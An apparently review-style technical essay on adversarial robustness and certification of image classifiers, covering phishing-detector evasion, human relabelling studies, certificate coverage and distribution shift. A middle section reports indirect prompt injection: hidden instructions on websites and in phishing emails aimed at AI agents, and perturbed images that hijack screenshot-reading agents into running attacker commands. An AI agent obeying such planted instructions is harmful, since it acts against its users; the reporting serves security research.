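Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, ran detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages and manually reviewed 6,000 that got through, 1,000 for each of six detectors. Four of the detectors work by recognising a brand's logo. Visible differences, such as a missing, recoloured or repositioned logo, accounted for 35%, 56%, 74% and 76% of these four detectors' misses. This category includes outdated logos, which may reflect attackers' laziness rather than evasion.

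In the remaining misses, the logo looked genuine to the reviewers. Many of these logos had similarity scores just below the detector's threshold, and Ji and colleagues suggest that some attackers may be manipulating them subtly. But a detector with a threshold will also narrowly miss some pages that nobody tampered with. Nearly all the logos that the team compared using a standard measure of structural similarity scored below 0.7, where identical images score 1. Such low scores would be surprising if the phishers had made only tiny changes to the reference logos. However, the researchers had to guess which logo each phisher had started from, so the scores don't rule out tiny changes.

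The team also compared subtle and visible changes directly. They altered the logos of 110 brands, put them back into screenshots and paired these with misspelt web addresses. With unaltered logos, a detector called Phishpedia caught 68% of the pages. Subtle perturbations from five standard attack methods reduced this to between 53% and 62%. Recolouring the logo reduced it to 18%, and removing the logo to 11%. Scaling the logo made no real difference, but a phisher with an image editor could still do far more damage to this detector than one using any of the five subtle methods.

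### Hidden from people, but not small

Attackers have recently found a new reason to hide things from people: they can plant instructions for AI agents, programs in which a language model reads web pages or emails and acts on a user's behalf. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers reports from April 2026 in which researchers at Google and the security company Forcepoint documented such instructions on public websites. Google's researchers drew on a store of two to three billion crawled pages a month. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has also observed hidden instructions on live sites, including some meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer.

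Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. One was a payment scam that posed as software documentation, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Both put instructions for AI agents in parts of the page that people never see. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

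These attackers want an input that looks normal to a person but means something else to a machine, which is close to what Gilmer and colleagues could not find a use for in 2018. But they do not get it by making small changes. When they move text off the screen, they can add whole sentences to the model's input without changing a pixel of the visible page. A norm ball around the page's image would miss the attack because the image is the same, and a small ball around its text would miss it because the added sentences fall outside the ball.

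### Where small perturbations do serve an attacker

A few months after Gilmer's paper, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, offered a case in which they considered the small-perturbation threat model "entirely appropriate". Some ad blockers find advertisements by looking at the page as a person would, using an image classifier. An advertising network that wants to evade one has good reasons to follow the standard rules:

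- The ad blocker runs on the user's own computer, so the network can download the classifier and study it in full.
- The network has to get a particular advertisement through and cannot keep trying new ones until one works, which rules out the test set attack.
- The user should not notice anything odd about the page.

The attackers here are real companies with money at stake. Facebook was already scrambling the code behind its "Sponsored" label, invisibly to users, so that ad blockers could not find it. Tramèr and colleagues showed that small perturbations could fool all seven visual detectors they tested, with success rates of 100%. Against detectors that examine a screenshot of the whole page, a single perturbation worked on nearly every combination of website and advertisement. The attacker can also take as long as it likes to prepare an attack that the ad blocker must respond to almost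 instantly.

This was a demonstration by researchers, not a record of what advertising networks did. It also does not determine a value for epsilon, since a network could accept a slightly visible change if the advertisement still looked good. The standard rules do not fit every attack in the paper. In one, a Facebook user posts an image that makes the ad blocker hide somebody else's post. That user can start from any picture, so the attack belongs in the non-suspicious row of the table.

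A newer case involves AI agents that operate a computer by reading screenshots. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) altered an image within a small l-infinity ball so that an agent seeing it on the screen would carry out the attacker's commands. The image could be a desktop background or a social media post, and it took up about a seventh of the screen. A person would see an ordinary picture. Keeping the perturbation small also kept it from disturbing the separate program that finds buttons and text in the screenshot.

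An image that the researchers tuned to a single screenshot failed completely on others. When they tuned one to a varied set of requests and screens, it worked on new requests and screens between 75% and 100% of the time, depending on the command and how randomly the model chose its words. If the agent encountered the image only after several steps of a task, success on new screens fell to between 38% and 67%. The attack needs access to the model's weights. One image could hijack three models they had optimised it for, but it did not transfer effectively to a fourth, closely related model.

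A certificate would be useful here, even if it were computed on the altered screenshot. If the agent's output is provably the same for every input within epsilon of that screenshot, and the attacker stayed within epsilon, then the original screenshot would have produced the same output. However, the models in this experiment have 11 and 90 billion parameters, while the largest certified networks described earlier have two billion and were designed to be easy to certify.

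For now, hidden text is the easier attack, since anyone can write it without access to a model's weights. That could change if, as Aichberger and colleagues argue, filters are getting better at catching malicious text while perturbed images remain hard to detect. Security companies are already exploring image attacks. Antipov (2026) reports in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* ("A picture that looks empty is a full-fledged command for AI") that the company DeepKeep demonstrated a seemingly blank image that led a model to create an extra administrator account.

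## Does a small distance mean the same content?

Local robustness is useful both for resisting attackers and for extending the known label of one example to the inputs around it. Extending a label this way requires a distance that is small when two images show the same thing and large when they don't. Under the usual norms, an image can be far from another image of the same thing and close to an image of something else.

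### A line that moves and a picture that fades

If a black image of 28 by 28 pixels contains a white vertical line, one pixel wide and running from top to bottom, moving the line one pixel to the right changes 28 pixels from white to black and another 28 from black to white. The picture still shows a vertical line. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the l0 distance between the two images is 56, the l2 distance is √56, or about 7.5, and the l-infinity distance is 1, the largest possible. An l-infinity ball around the original image therefore needs an epsilon of at least 1 to contain the shifted image, and at epsilon = 1 it contains every possible image.

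A slight shift and rotation can also put a photograph at a large distance from the original. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two small photographs that other researchers had altered in this way. The l-infinity distance from the originals was at least 0.87, and at least 3,010 of the 3,072 numbers in each image had changed. A network classified the altered dog as a cat and the altered horse as a truck. A useful requirement ought to cover these mistakes, but a norm ball of any sensible size does not contain the altered images.

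The ball can also be too large. Once epsilon reaches 0.5, the uniformly grey image from the previous section lies in every l-infinity ball, so a three and a seven cannot both have certificates for their true labels. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) shows that, as a result, no classifier for a two-class problem can have an accuracy above one half at this radius.

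For images that resemble each other, the conflict starts at a smaller radius. If two images are a distance d apart, the image halfway between them is d/2 from each, so the two originals cannot both have certificates for different labels once epsilon reaches d/2. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) lists the smallest distances between classes in several datasets. In a set of 10,000 small traffic-sign images, the closest pair with different labels was 0.07 apart in l-infinity. For that pair, the conflict begins at epsilon = 0.035, or about 9/255.

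### Two kinds of error

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) named the two errors that result. Both involve an input x that the network labels correctly and a second input x* within epsilon of x.

- In a sensitivity adversarial example, the network's label changes: f(x*) ≠ f(x). The definition assumes that the true label has stayed the same.
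- In an invariance adversarial example, the true label changes to that of another class, but the network's label does not: f(x*) = f(x).

A certificate proves that a ball contains no sensitivity adversarial examples. The same proof guarantees that any image in the ball whose true class differs from that of the image at the center is an invariance adversarial example.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper from the same group, illustrates this with an extreme case. A network that gives every input the same label has no sensitivity adversarial examples, but it is wrong about every input from any other class. A more realistic case is an MNIST classifier that begins by turning each pixel fully black or fully white, depending on whether it is above 0.5. This step removes most perturbations, which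 makes the classifier very robust in l-infinity. But it can also make an image that people read as a one identical to an image that they read as a four, and the rest of the classifier then cannot distinguish them.

Testing only for sensitivity errors or only for invariance errors can miss the other kind. Jacobsen's team considered points in 500 dimensions that lie on one of two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3. Their classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on, but it measures the distance from the centre using only 490 of the 500 coordinates. It is nearly perfect on random test points. An attacker can still cause a sensitivity error by sliding a point along the outer sphere, moving more of its length into the ten ignored coordinates, until the classifier mistakes it for an inner point. The attacker can also cause an invariance error by pushing an inner point outwards along the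 ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, without changing the classifier's answer. The first attack fails on inner points and the second fails on outer points.

### The dilemma over epsilon

Tramèr's team traces both errors to what they call distance-oracle misalignment, where the oracle is whoever supplies the true label. A distance is aligned with the oracle if, for every input x, all inputs with the same true label as x are closer to x than any input with a different label. The moved line is enough to make l-infinity misaligned, because it is at distance 1 from the original, while the grey image, which shows no line, is at distance 0.5.

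Let x be an input where such an exception occurs. Let epsilon* be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label, and let x2 be the image that this change produces. Because of the misalignment, another image x1 has the same true label as x but is at least as far from x as x2 is.

- If epsilon is below epsilon*, the ball contains neither image. The requirement is correct, since everything in the ball has the same true label, but it does not cover x1, and the network may get x1 wrong.
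- If epsilon is epsilon* or more, the ball contains x2, and any network that meets the requirement is certain to get x2 wrong.

No value of epsilon avoids both problems, but too large a ball is worse because it makes the requirement false, while too small a ball only leaves a true requirement incomplete. The natural reply to the criticism is therefore to choose a smaller epsilon. How much this helps depends on how small epsilon* is for real images, and finding that out requires human judgments.

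### Digits that people relabel

Tramèr and colleagues built an automatic search for changes that give an image a different true label. For each of 100 random MNIST test digits, they slightly rotated, shifted, sheared and resized the training images of other digits, then looked for one that lined up closely with the original. For l-infinity, they moved the original's pixels towards this target as far as epsilon allowed. For l0, they copied over only the patches of pixels that seemed to matter, 26 pixels on average. One author also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

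Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An altered digit counted as a success if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

| Altered digits | Share that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| l0, automated | 55% |
| l-infinity, epsilon = 0.3, automated | 21% |
| l-infinity, epsilon = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| l-infinity, epsilon = 0.4, automated | 37% |
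| l-infinity, epsilon = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

None of the 100 unaltered digits met this test. The difference between the last two rows suggests that the automated search misses many images that a person can find, which would make the automated figures lower limits.

The team then tested a network from another group that had a certified accuracy of 87% at epsilon = 0.4. On the automated examples for that radius, the network gave the original test label 96% of the time but agreed with the people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made examples, it agreed with them on 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

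These two figures follow almost directly from the table, since people had relabelled 37% and 88% of the images and a network that never changes its answer will agree with them on the other 63% and 12%. The proof was correct and the network behaved as it guaranteed, but the requirement was wrong because, at this radius, most of the balls tested by hand contain an image that people read as a different digit.

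The results for epsilon = 0.3 matter more in practice because this is a standard radius for MNIST, and the best certified accuracy in the first section's table is 93.98%. If 26% of test digits have a relabelled image within 0.3, then at least about a fifth of all test digits count towards that score even though their certificates guarantee that the network misclassifies the relabelled image. This estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it means that part of a high score at this radius reflects a fault in the network.

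Networks without any defence did better on the relabelled digits. At epsilon = 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people's new label on 51% of them, while Binary-ABS, a network that holds up well against ordinary l-infinity attacks at that radius, agreed on 8%. At epsilon = 0.3, the figures were 33% and 0%. Each comparison involves fewer than a hundred images. This direction is expected, because a network that keeps the original label throughout the ball can't agree with any of the new labels.

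### Why test scores do not reveal the problem

A network can fail to respond to meaningful changes and still do well on ordinary test images. Tramèr's group uses a small mathematical model to explain why. In a simplified version, each input contains two numbers. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second is 1 or −1. Its sign has almost nothing to do with the label in the world at large, but matches it 99% of the time in the tidied-up dataset. A network that uses only the second number is 99% accurate on that dataset, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its output. Yet a change of just over 0.5 to the first number alters the true label while the network's output stays the same.

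In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may act as the second number. The researchers presume that brightness is generally a poor clue to whether a digit is an eight, but in this dataset it is a fairly good one, and it survives perturbations of 0.4. Using such clues raises certified accuracy, and the score does not reveal the error because the test images come from the same tidy source as the training images.

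The strongest opposing evidence comes from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), which reports that images with different labels in standard datasets are much further apart than the usual radii require, except for a few very noisy examples. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the separation is 0.212 in l-infinity, nearly seven times the usual epsilon of 0.031. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) gives half the separation as 0.106 for CIFAR-10 and 0.369 for MNIST. It also proves that a simple two-layer network could reach 100% certified accuracy at those radii by acting as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest stored example.

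So a single network could meet the requirement at epsilon = 0.3 for every digit in MNIST. Yet people gave a different label to between a fifth and a quarter of the digits that Tramèr's team altered within that radius. We can use the distances between images in a dataset to check whether the requirements around them contradict each other, but not whether the requirements are right, because a nearby image with a different true label need not be in the dataset.

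### A distance that always matches the label

An aligned distance would remove the dilemma, but Lemma 4 in the same paper shows that this requires a distance good enough to classify perfectly with one labeled example per class. For handwritten digits, someone with such a distance and one example of each digit from zero to nine could label every new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. If the new image is a three, alignment guarantees that it is closer to the example of a three than to the other nine examples.

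Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance if we define the distance between two images as 0 when they have the same label and 1 when they don't. Building an aligned distance is therefore exactly as hard as building a perfect classifier. Pixel distances are far from aligned. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that even when all the classes are well separated, an image can be closer to an example of another class than to examples of its own.

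Researchers have tried to measure similarity of content better by training distances on human judgements. The best known, LPIPS, compares how a neural network responds to two images. In a study with human participants, *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS tracked how visible a change was across several types of attack. But *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that changes too small to see can often reverse which of two images such a measure rates as more like a third. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) found that the version of LPIPS used in earlier work could not separate changes that preserve the true label from changes that alter it, but that a version built on an adversarially trained network could. A specification based on such a distance inherits the errors of the second network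 used to compute it, roughly as one would expect from the lemma.

Lemma 4 rules out an easy general formula for "same content", but it does not rule out correct specifications for particular inputs. The lemma concerns a distance that is right about every pair of inputs, and a verifier needs far less than that. A specification for one example needs only a region around it that stays within its class. For instance, anyone can see that slightly dimming one pixel in an image of a three leaves it a three, even if they can't define what a three is.

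### What people see and what they notice

Like Tramèr's experiment with digits, a study by Sharif and colleagues provides evidence from people. Its 399 participants labeled small images in three versions: unaltered, altered to fool only a network, and altered to fool people as well. Within each experiment, the two altered versions were about the same distance from the original. The table gives the share of participants' labels that were correct.

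| Dataset and distance | Unaltered | Altered to fool only the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l0, about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 = 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity = 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the digits, a member of the team edited the third version by hand, and participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as others were in their right ones. For the photographs, confidence fell sharply, probably because many of them had become unclear instead of turning into something else. The distances are also large. An l-infinity distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual radius of 8/255, and Sharif's team accepts that smaller thresholds might not fool people at all.

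In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) analysed results from 42 participants who strengthened a change to an image step by step until it looked just different from the original. Two of the changes each altered 288 red values in a picture of a cat by equal amounts, one scattered over the picture and the other on the cat's eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered change at 62 brightness steps and the change to the eyes at 37. Any norm that depends only on the sizes of the pixel changes treats the two as equal at the same strength, so this comparison is evidence against all such norms, whatever the threshold. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) collected human ratings of adversarial images and also concluded that the usual norms do not correlate with human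 judgement.

A certificate requires every image in the norm ball to have the same true label, even if people can notice differences between them. A cat with reddened eyes is still a cat, and a network should label it as one. Sen's results undermine the claim that all changes within a norm ball are invisible, which matters when an attacker has to hide from an observer. Everything in the ball could still have the same true label if epsilon is small enough.

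### Choosing a smaller epsilon

Tramèr's group tested this reply by training networks adversarially at values of epsilon from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained at larger values agreed less with people on the relabelled digits, and even those trained at values below 0.1 agreed less than an undefended network did. They conclude that conservative radii also make networks excessively invariant.

The experiment doesn't show that the smaller requirement is wrong, because the relabelled digits were 0.3 or 0.4 away from the originals, and a certificate at 0.1 doesn't constrain the network at those distances. As a side effect, adversarial training made networks ignore changes much larger than the ones they trained on. It didn't make them reliably robust to larger attacks, since a network trained at 0.2 withstood attacks at 0.3 on only 6% of images. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training made networks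 agree more often with the human labels, but those trained at large radii still agreed less often than the undefended network.

Networks trained without norm balls can also have this fault. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered CIFAR-10 photographs by an l2 distance of up to 16 while keeping an ordinary network's label and confidence unchanged. A second network, used as a stand-in for people, recognised only about 49% of the most heavily altered images, and a pilot with five people also found a gap between human and network recognition. Adversarial training did not change the attack's success. The altered photographs turn into coloured noise rather than images of another class, so they do not meet Tramèr's definition of invariance adversarial examples.

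Using MNIST also limits what we can conclude from the main experiment. The researchers chose it because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to large perturbations. But its digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so the researchers could turn one digit into another by comparing pixels. The epsilon of 0.3 is also nearly ten times the 8/255 usually used for colour photographs. We would need experiments on photographs to determine whether the smaller radius is safe.

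Addepalli and colleagues treat 8/255 as safe for CIFAR-10, but say that some changes alter the true label at 16/255 and many do at 32/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested the smallest of these radii in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Their best network, when attacked within 8/255, mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the altered versions. By the team's criteria, 727 no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that the picture had come to look like another class. The rest were ambiguous.

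About 280 images, or just under 3% of the test set, therefore come close to meeting the definition of a changed true label. The sample of people was very small and far from independent. The true share could also be higher, because the attack searched for images that fool one network rather than people. Even so, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 looks like a mostly correct requirement with some false cases, unlike 0.4 on MNIST.

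For larger photographs, the changes that alter content are far bigger than anything verifiers can certify. Tramèr's paper includes an ImageNet photograph in which replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by an l2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size is invisible. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks to search for changes that alter how people classify an image. At an l2 distance of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. For comparison, two ImageNet photographs are typically 130 apart. When the changes were aimed at a class chosen in advance, people picked that class 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Participants saw each image for 0.2 seconds, but varying this between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

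The ImageNet certificates in the first section had l2 radii of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 1. At those sizes, the requirement is very likely correct for a typical photograph with one large object. The reply therefore works for such images, but balls this small leave out the moved line, the rotated dog and nearly every other harmless change.

The assumption that a small distance means the same content is less reliable when the important object is small or faint. Suppose a pedestrian in fog takes up ten by ten pixels and differs from a plain background by 0.03 in each of the three colour values. Erasing the pedestrian changes the image by 0.03 in l-infinity distance, which is within the usual limit of 8/255, and by 0.03 × √300, or about 0.5, in l2 distance, which is within the certified radius of 1. A certificate for the original image at either radius would guarantee that the network gives the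 same answer when the pedestrian is gone.

The largest safe epsilon thus depends on what is in the picture, as Katz and colleagues suspected when they said that it differs between inputs. Sharif and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for every image, but note that this would need either an automatic method, which nobody had, or a person to judge each image. Engineers can avoid judging each image only if they base epsilon on something other than its content, such as the known error of a sensor.

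## How many of the inputs met in deployment does a certificate cover?

Even if engineers find a safe epsilon for every example, certificates computed in advance cover only the balls around examples already collected. When a deployed network receives a new input, one of these certificates applies only if the input falls inside its ball.

The data manifold is the set of inputs that a network will receive in operation, and it is usually a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. Most 28 by 28 grids of grey values, for example, look like static, which an MNIST classifier does not need to classify. Cordeiro and colleagues propose limiting specifications to the manifold. This is reasonable for normal operation, but an attacker may submit inputs from outside it.

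Researchers usually replace the manifold with a set of small balls around known examples. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) calls this practice "data as specification" and measures how much of the manifold the balls cover.

### Balls around known images

On MNIST, l-infinity balls around the training images contained none of the test images at a radius of 0.05, the largest used in the 2021 verification competition's MNIST benchmarks. Even the two most similar images in each class were further apart than that. A follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), still found no test images inside the balls at a radius of 0.2. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) reports that the two closest images in the MNIST test set are 0.33 apart.

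Adversarial examples keep the balls too small to reach the test images. The 2022 paper shows a test image of a one and the training image closest to it. An adversarial example that the network classifies as an eight lies only 0.2 from the training image, so the certified ball around the training image must have a radius below 0.2, and the test image is further away than that.

Coverage also depends on how many values each input contains. A new MNIST digit falls inside an l-infinity ball only if it matches a known digit to within epsilon at all 784 pixels, and a slightly thicker stroke is enough to break the match. Balls can cover the whole space when there are few values. The collision-avoidance network takes five, and if each ranged from 0 to 1, 100,000 balls of radius 0.05 would cover every combination. Covering every possible MNIST image with balls of radius 0.1 would take 5^784 of them,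 a number with 548 digits. Real digits occupy only a small part of that space, but 60,000 training images are still far too few to cover that part.

One way to cover every input is to compute a certificate for each one as it arrives. This takes little computation for a network with a known Lipschitz constant. But without a label, the certificate shows only that the prediction stays the same within the ball around that input, not that it is correct. A certificate around a labelled training image can show that the prediction is correct throughout its ball, but on MNIST no new image falls inside such a ball.

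Another way to estimate coverage is to treat the test set as a sample. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen explain that designers want to know whether a network is robust in all the "relevant" balls. Nobody can formally define which balls those are, so designers check the ones around test images, with no guarantee for the rest. The results still support a statistical estimate for new images from the same source: if 65% of 10,000 test images hold certificates, then 65% of new images would too, give or take a percentage point. The estimate does not apply to images from a different source.

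### Describing a class by its neurons

Geng's team proposed replacing the ball with a neural activation pattern, a list of neurons that are each in the same state, on or off, for most inputs of a class. A ReLU neuron is on if it outputs a positive number and off if it outputs zero.

1. Run all the training images of one digit through the network and record which neurons each image turns on.
2. Choose a threshold, such as 0.99. If at least 99% of the images turn a neuron on, the pattern requires it to be on. If at most 1% do, the pattern requires it to be off. The pattern ignores all other neurons.
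3. Use a verifier to prove that the network gives this digit as the label for every possible input that fits the pattern.

The toy network from the first section shows how an activation pattern can cover more inputs than a ball. Suppose h2 is off for nearly all examples of class A, while h1 varies. The pattern is then "h2 is off", which holds whenever x1 + x2 is at most 1. With h2 at 0, the margin is h1 + 0.1, which is at least 0.1, so the network assigns label A to every input that fits the pattern. If x1 and x2 each range from 0 to 1, the pattern covers half of all possible inputs, while the ball certified earlier at epsilon = 0.2 covers 16%.

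For MNIST, the team used a network with four layers of 256 neurons. At a threshold of 0.99, the verifier proved the pattern for the digit one, and 959 of the 1,135 ones in the test set fit that pattern. The 84% that the paper's abstract gives for MNIST as a whole comes from this result. The table shows how coverage changes with the threshold, and its last two columns are sums of the paper's counts for all ten digits.

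| Threshold | Test images of a one that fit the pattern for one | Test images that fit their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 99% | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 84% | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 11% | 7.8% | 0 |

A lower threshold puts more neurons into the pattern, because fewer images have to agree about each neuron. As a result, fewer images fit the pattern. At a threshold of 1.00, the researchers could construct an input that fits the patterns of any two digits at once, so those patterns can't all guarantee the label. At 0.99, they proved that no input fits two patterns.

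The 2024 follow-up looked for neurons that a pattern doesn't need. Its most thorough method drops one neuron at a time, runs the verifier again, and restores the neuron if the proof fails. For the digits zero, one and four, this reduced the patterns from between 712 and 751 neurons to between 480 and 506. The shorter patterns covered 97% to 99% of the test images of those digits, but each took more than 700 verifier runs to find. (The same paper gives the original method's coverage for the digit one as 70%, rather than the earlier 84%.)

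These results depend on MNIST being easy. On CIFAR-10, no pattern existed at a threshold of 1.00, and the 2022 experiments combined patterns with norm balls instead of using patterns alone. At a radius of 0.12, the verifier succeeded on three of seven images, and it ruled out only one wrong class for each image. For VGG-19, an older ImageNet network, the follow-up could estimate patterns but not verify them.

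### A specification taken from the network

Geng and colleagues describe their verified pattern as a candidate "machine-checkable definition of digit 1", but the definition comes from the network it is supposed to check. Researchers pick the pattern's neurons by observing the network, and they can adjust the threshold until the proof succeeds. A ball and its label, by contrast, exist before the network is trained, so a bad network can fail the requirement.

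If a network has learned a wrong rule, its pattern can therefore contain the same rule. Tramèr's group suspected that some MNIST networks rely on the number of bright pixels. If a network recognised 1s by their brightness, its pattern for 1 would include the neurons that respond to brightness, and the verifier could certify a meaningless picture with the right brightness as a 1. In the toy network, the input (0.1, 0.9) fits the pattern and gets the label A, but the proof does not depend on whether the input belongs to class A.

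The last column of the table shows roughly how often this happens with ordinary digits. At a threshold of 0.99, 24 test images fit the pattern of a digit other than their own, and the network is certain to mislabel them wherever the verifier has proved the pattern. Another 7,815 images fit the right pattern, so a match was correct 99.7% of the time. This is a good result, but it comes from counting labelled images, and the proof shows only that the network's answer agrees with the pattern. Geng's team attributed many of the disagreements to the dataset, since some of the images also look like the other digit to people.

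Patterns also cannot serve as requirements for an untrained network, and two networks with different neurons cannot share one. They may be more useful for flagging inputs that fit none of them. In the follow-up's experiment on VGG-19, which used 100 adversarial examples for each chosen photograph, none of the adversarial examples fit the unverified patterns. But each pattern covered only about 40% of the training images in its class, so this method would also flag most ordinary photographs. The attacks were standard ones designed to fool the network, and an attacker who knew about the patterns could also try to make inputs fit them.

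### New photographs, video and weather

A network that resists small changes to its inputs might also perform better under new conditions, even when the new inputs lie outside every ball. A natural distribution shift is a change in where the inputs come from, such as a new camera or a different season. The experiments below mostly concern networks trained or tested against norm-ball attacks rather than networks with certificates.

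The largest of the older studies is by Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, who tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. A network that does better on the standard test set usually does better on new photographs as well, so they subtracted this effect:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − the accuracy predicted from the standard test set.

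Effective robustness is a network's accuracy on new images beyond what its accuracy on the original test set predicts, where the prediction is based on networks with ordinary training. One set of new images was ImageNetV2, which other researchers had collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test set. Among the networks with special training or extra data, robustness to norm-ball attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so the first was almost no use for predicting the second.

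Adversarial training did help with video, where the difference between neighbouring frames is the natural change most like a small perturbation. The team scored each network on its worst answer among neighbouring frames, which look nearly identical to people. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. However, adversarially trained networks of one standard design were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on these worst frames than their ordinary counterparts. They lost less accuracy from frame to frame, but their accuracy was lower to begin with.

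A clearer success came on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. One adversarially trained network beat its ordinary counterpart there by 5.7 points, but it also had extra layers for removing noise, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gain.

In the more recent *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to recognise 14 kinds of traffic sign and tested them on five levels of rain and snow. In the heaviest rain, networks with ordinary training were 57.9% accurate, while those with adversarial training at an l-infinity radius of 8/255 were 54.0% accurate. In the heaviest snow, both were below 70%. Networks trained on realistic weather images from a generative model reached up to 70.2% in the rain and 76.2% in the snow. These networks had an advantage because the generative model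 had learned what such weather looks like, but that advantage doesn't explain why norm-ball adversarial training did no better than ordinary training.

Robustness to one natural change may not carry over to another either. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that networks tuned on blurred photographs improved on new blurred photographs but hardly changed on noisy ones, and that networks tuned on noise showed the reverse. Despite the title, the tuning used ordinary blur and noise rather than worst-case changes within a ball.

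### When training on perturbations helps

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied why the effect can be positive or negative. They considered data with two cues, one that always indicates the right class and one that usually does. In bird photographs, the bird's shape might be the reliable cue and the background the less reliable one, because most but not all land birds in the training set appear on land. A network that relies on the background will fail on land birds photographed elsewhere.

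A simplified calculation shows how perturbations can help a network rely on an object's shape rather than its background. Suppose each cue has a value of 1 when it points to the right class and −1 when it points to the wrong one. If the shape is always right, its average value is 1. If the background is right 70% of the time, its average value is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An l-infinity attack that pushes both cues 0.2 towards the wrong class reduces the shape's value from 1 to 0.8 and the background's from 0.4 to 0.2. The shape loses a fifth of its value while the background loses half, so the shape becomes relatively more useful to a network trained on the attacked images.

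If the background is right 95% of the time, it contributes 0.9 on average, and the attack weakens both cues by about the same proportion, so the cue that is easier to read has the advantage. If a clear background counts twice as much, its average falls only from 1.8 to 1.6, and the attack pushes the network towards the background.

This matches what Wang's team found in theory and on synthetic data. Perturbations in l-infinity improved robustness to a shift when the unreliable cue was only moderately misleading. In heavily skewed data, they helped if the reliable cue was easier to separate and could do harm if it was not. The team analysed simple linear classifiers, so the result shows that these effects are possible, but not how often they occur with photographs. Still, anyone who expects such a benefit needs to know which cues will stop working in deployment.

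Certificates can also limit the effect of a shift directly. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a bound on a network's average loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are, when the inputs come from a new source. Roughly, the average loss can rise by at most the network's certified sensitivity times the average distance the inputs would have to move to turn the old source into the new one. The proof assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same.

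This extends a guarantee to unseen inputs, but only if we know how far the new source is from the old one. The bound also depends on how much harmless changes add to that distance. As the first section showed, brightening an MNIST image by 0.1 moves it an l2 distance of 2.8. If every image became that much brighter and the sensitivity were 1, the bound would allow the average loss to rise by 2.8, which guarantees nothing for a loss that runs from 0 to 1.

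### How much does one published figure say?

Certified accuracy on a test set can estimate how many new inputs from the same source will have certificates, but only for the network tested. Another network trained the same way may score differently. Among Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks, which differed only in their random seed, the share of images with certificates varied by up to 83 percentage points.

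The choice of epsilon explains much of this. The average certified share fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. With so steep a drop, networks that lose their certificates at slightly different radii will have very different certified shares at the same radius. These radii are also much smaller than the usual 0.1 and 0.3, and the networks were not trained for verification. Such training greatly reduces these swings.

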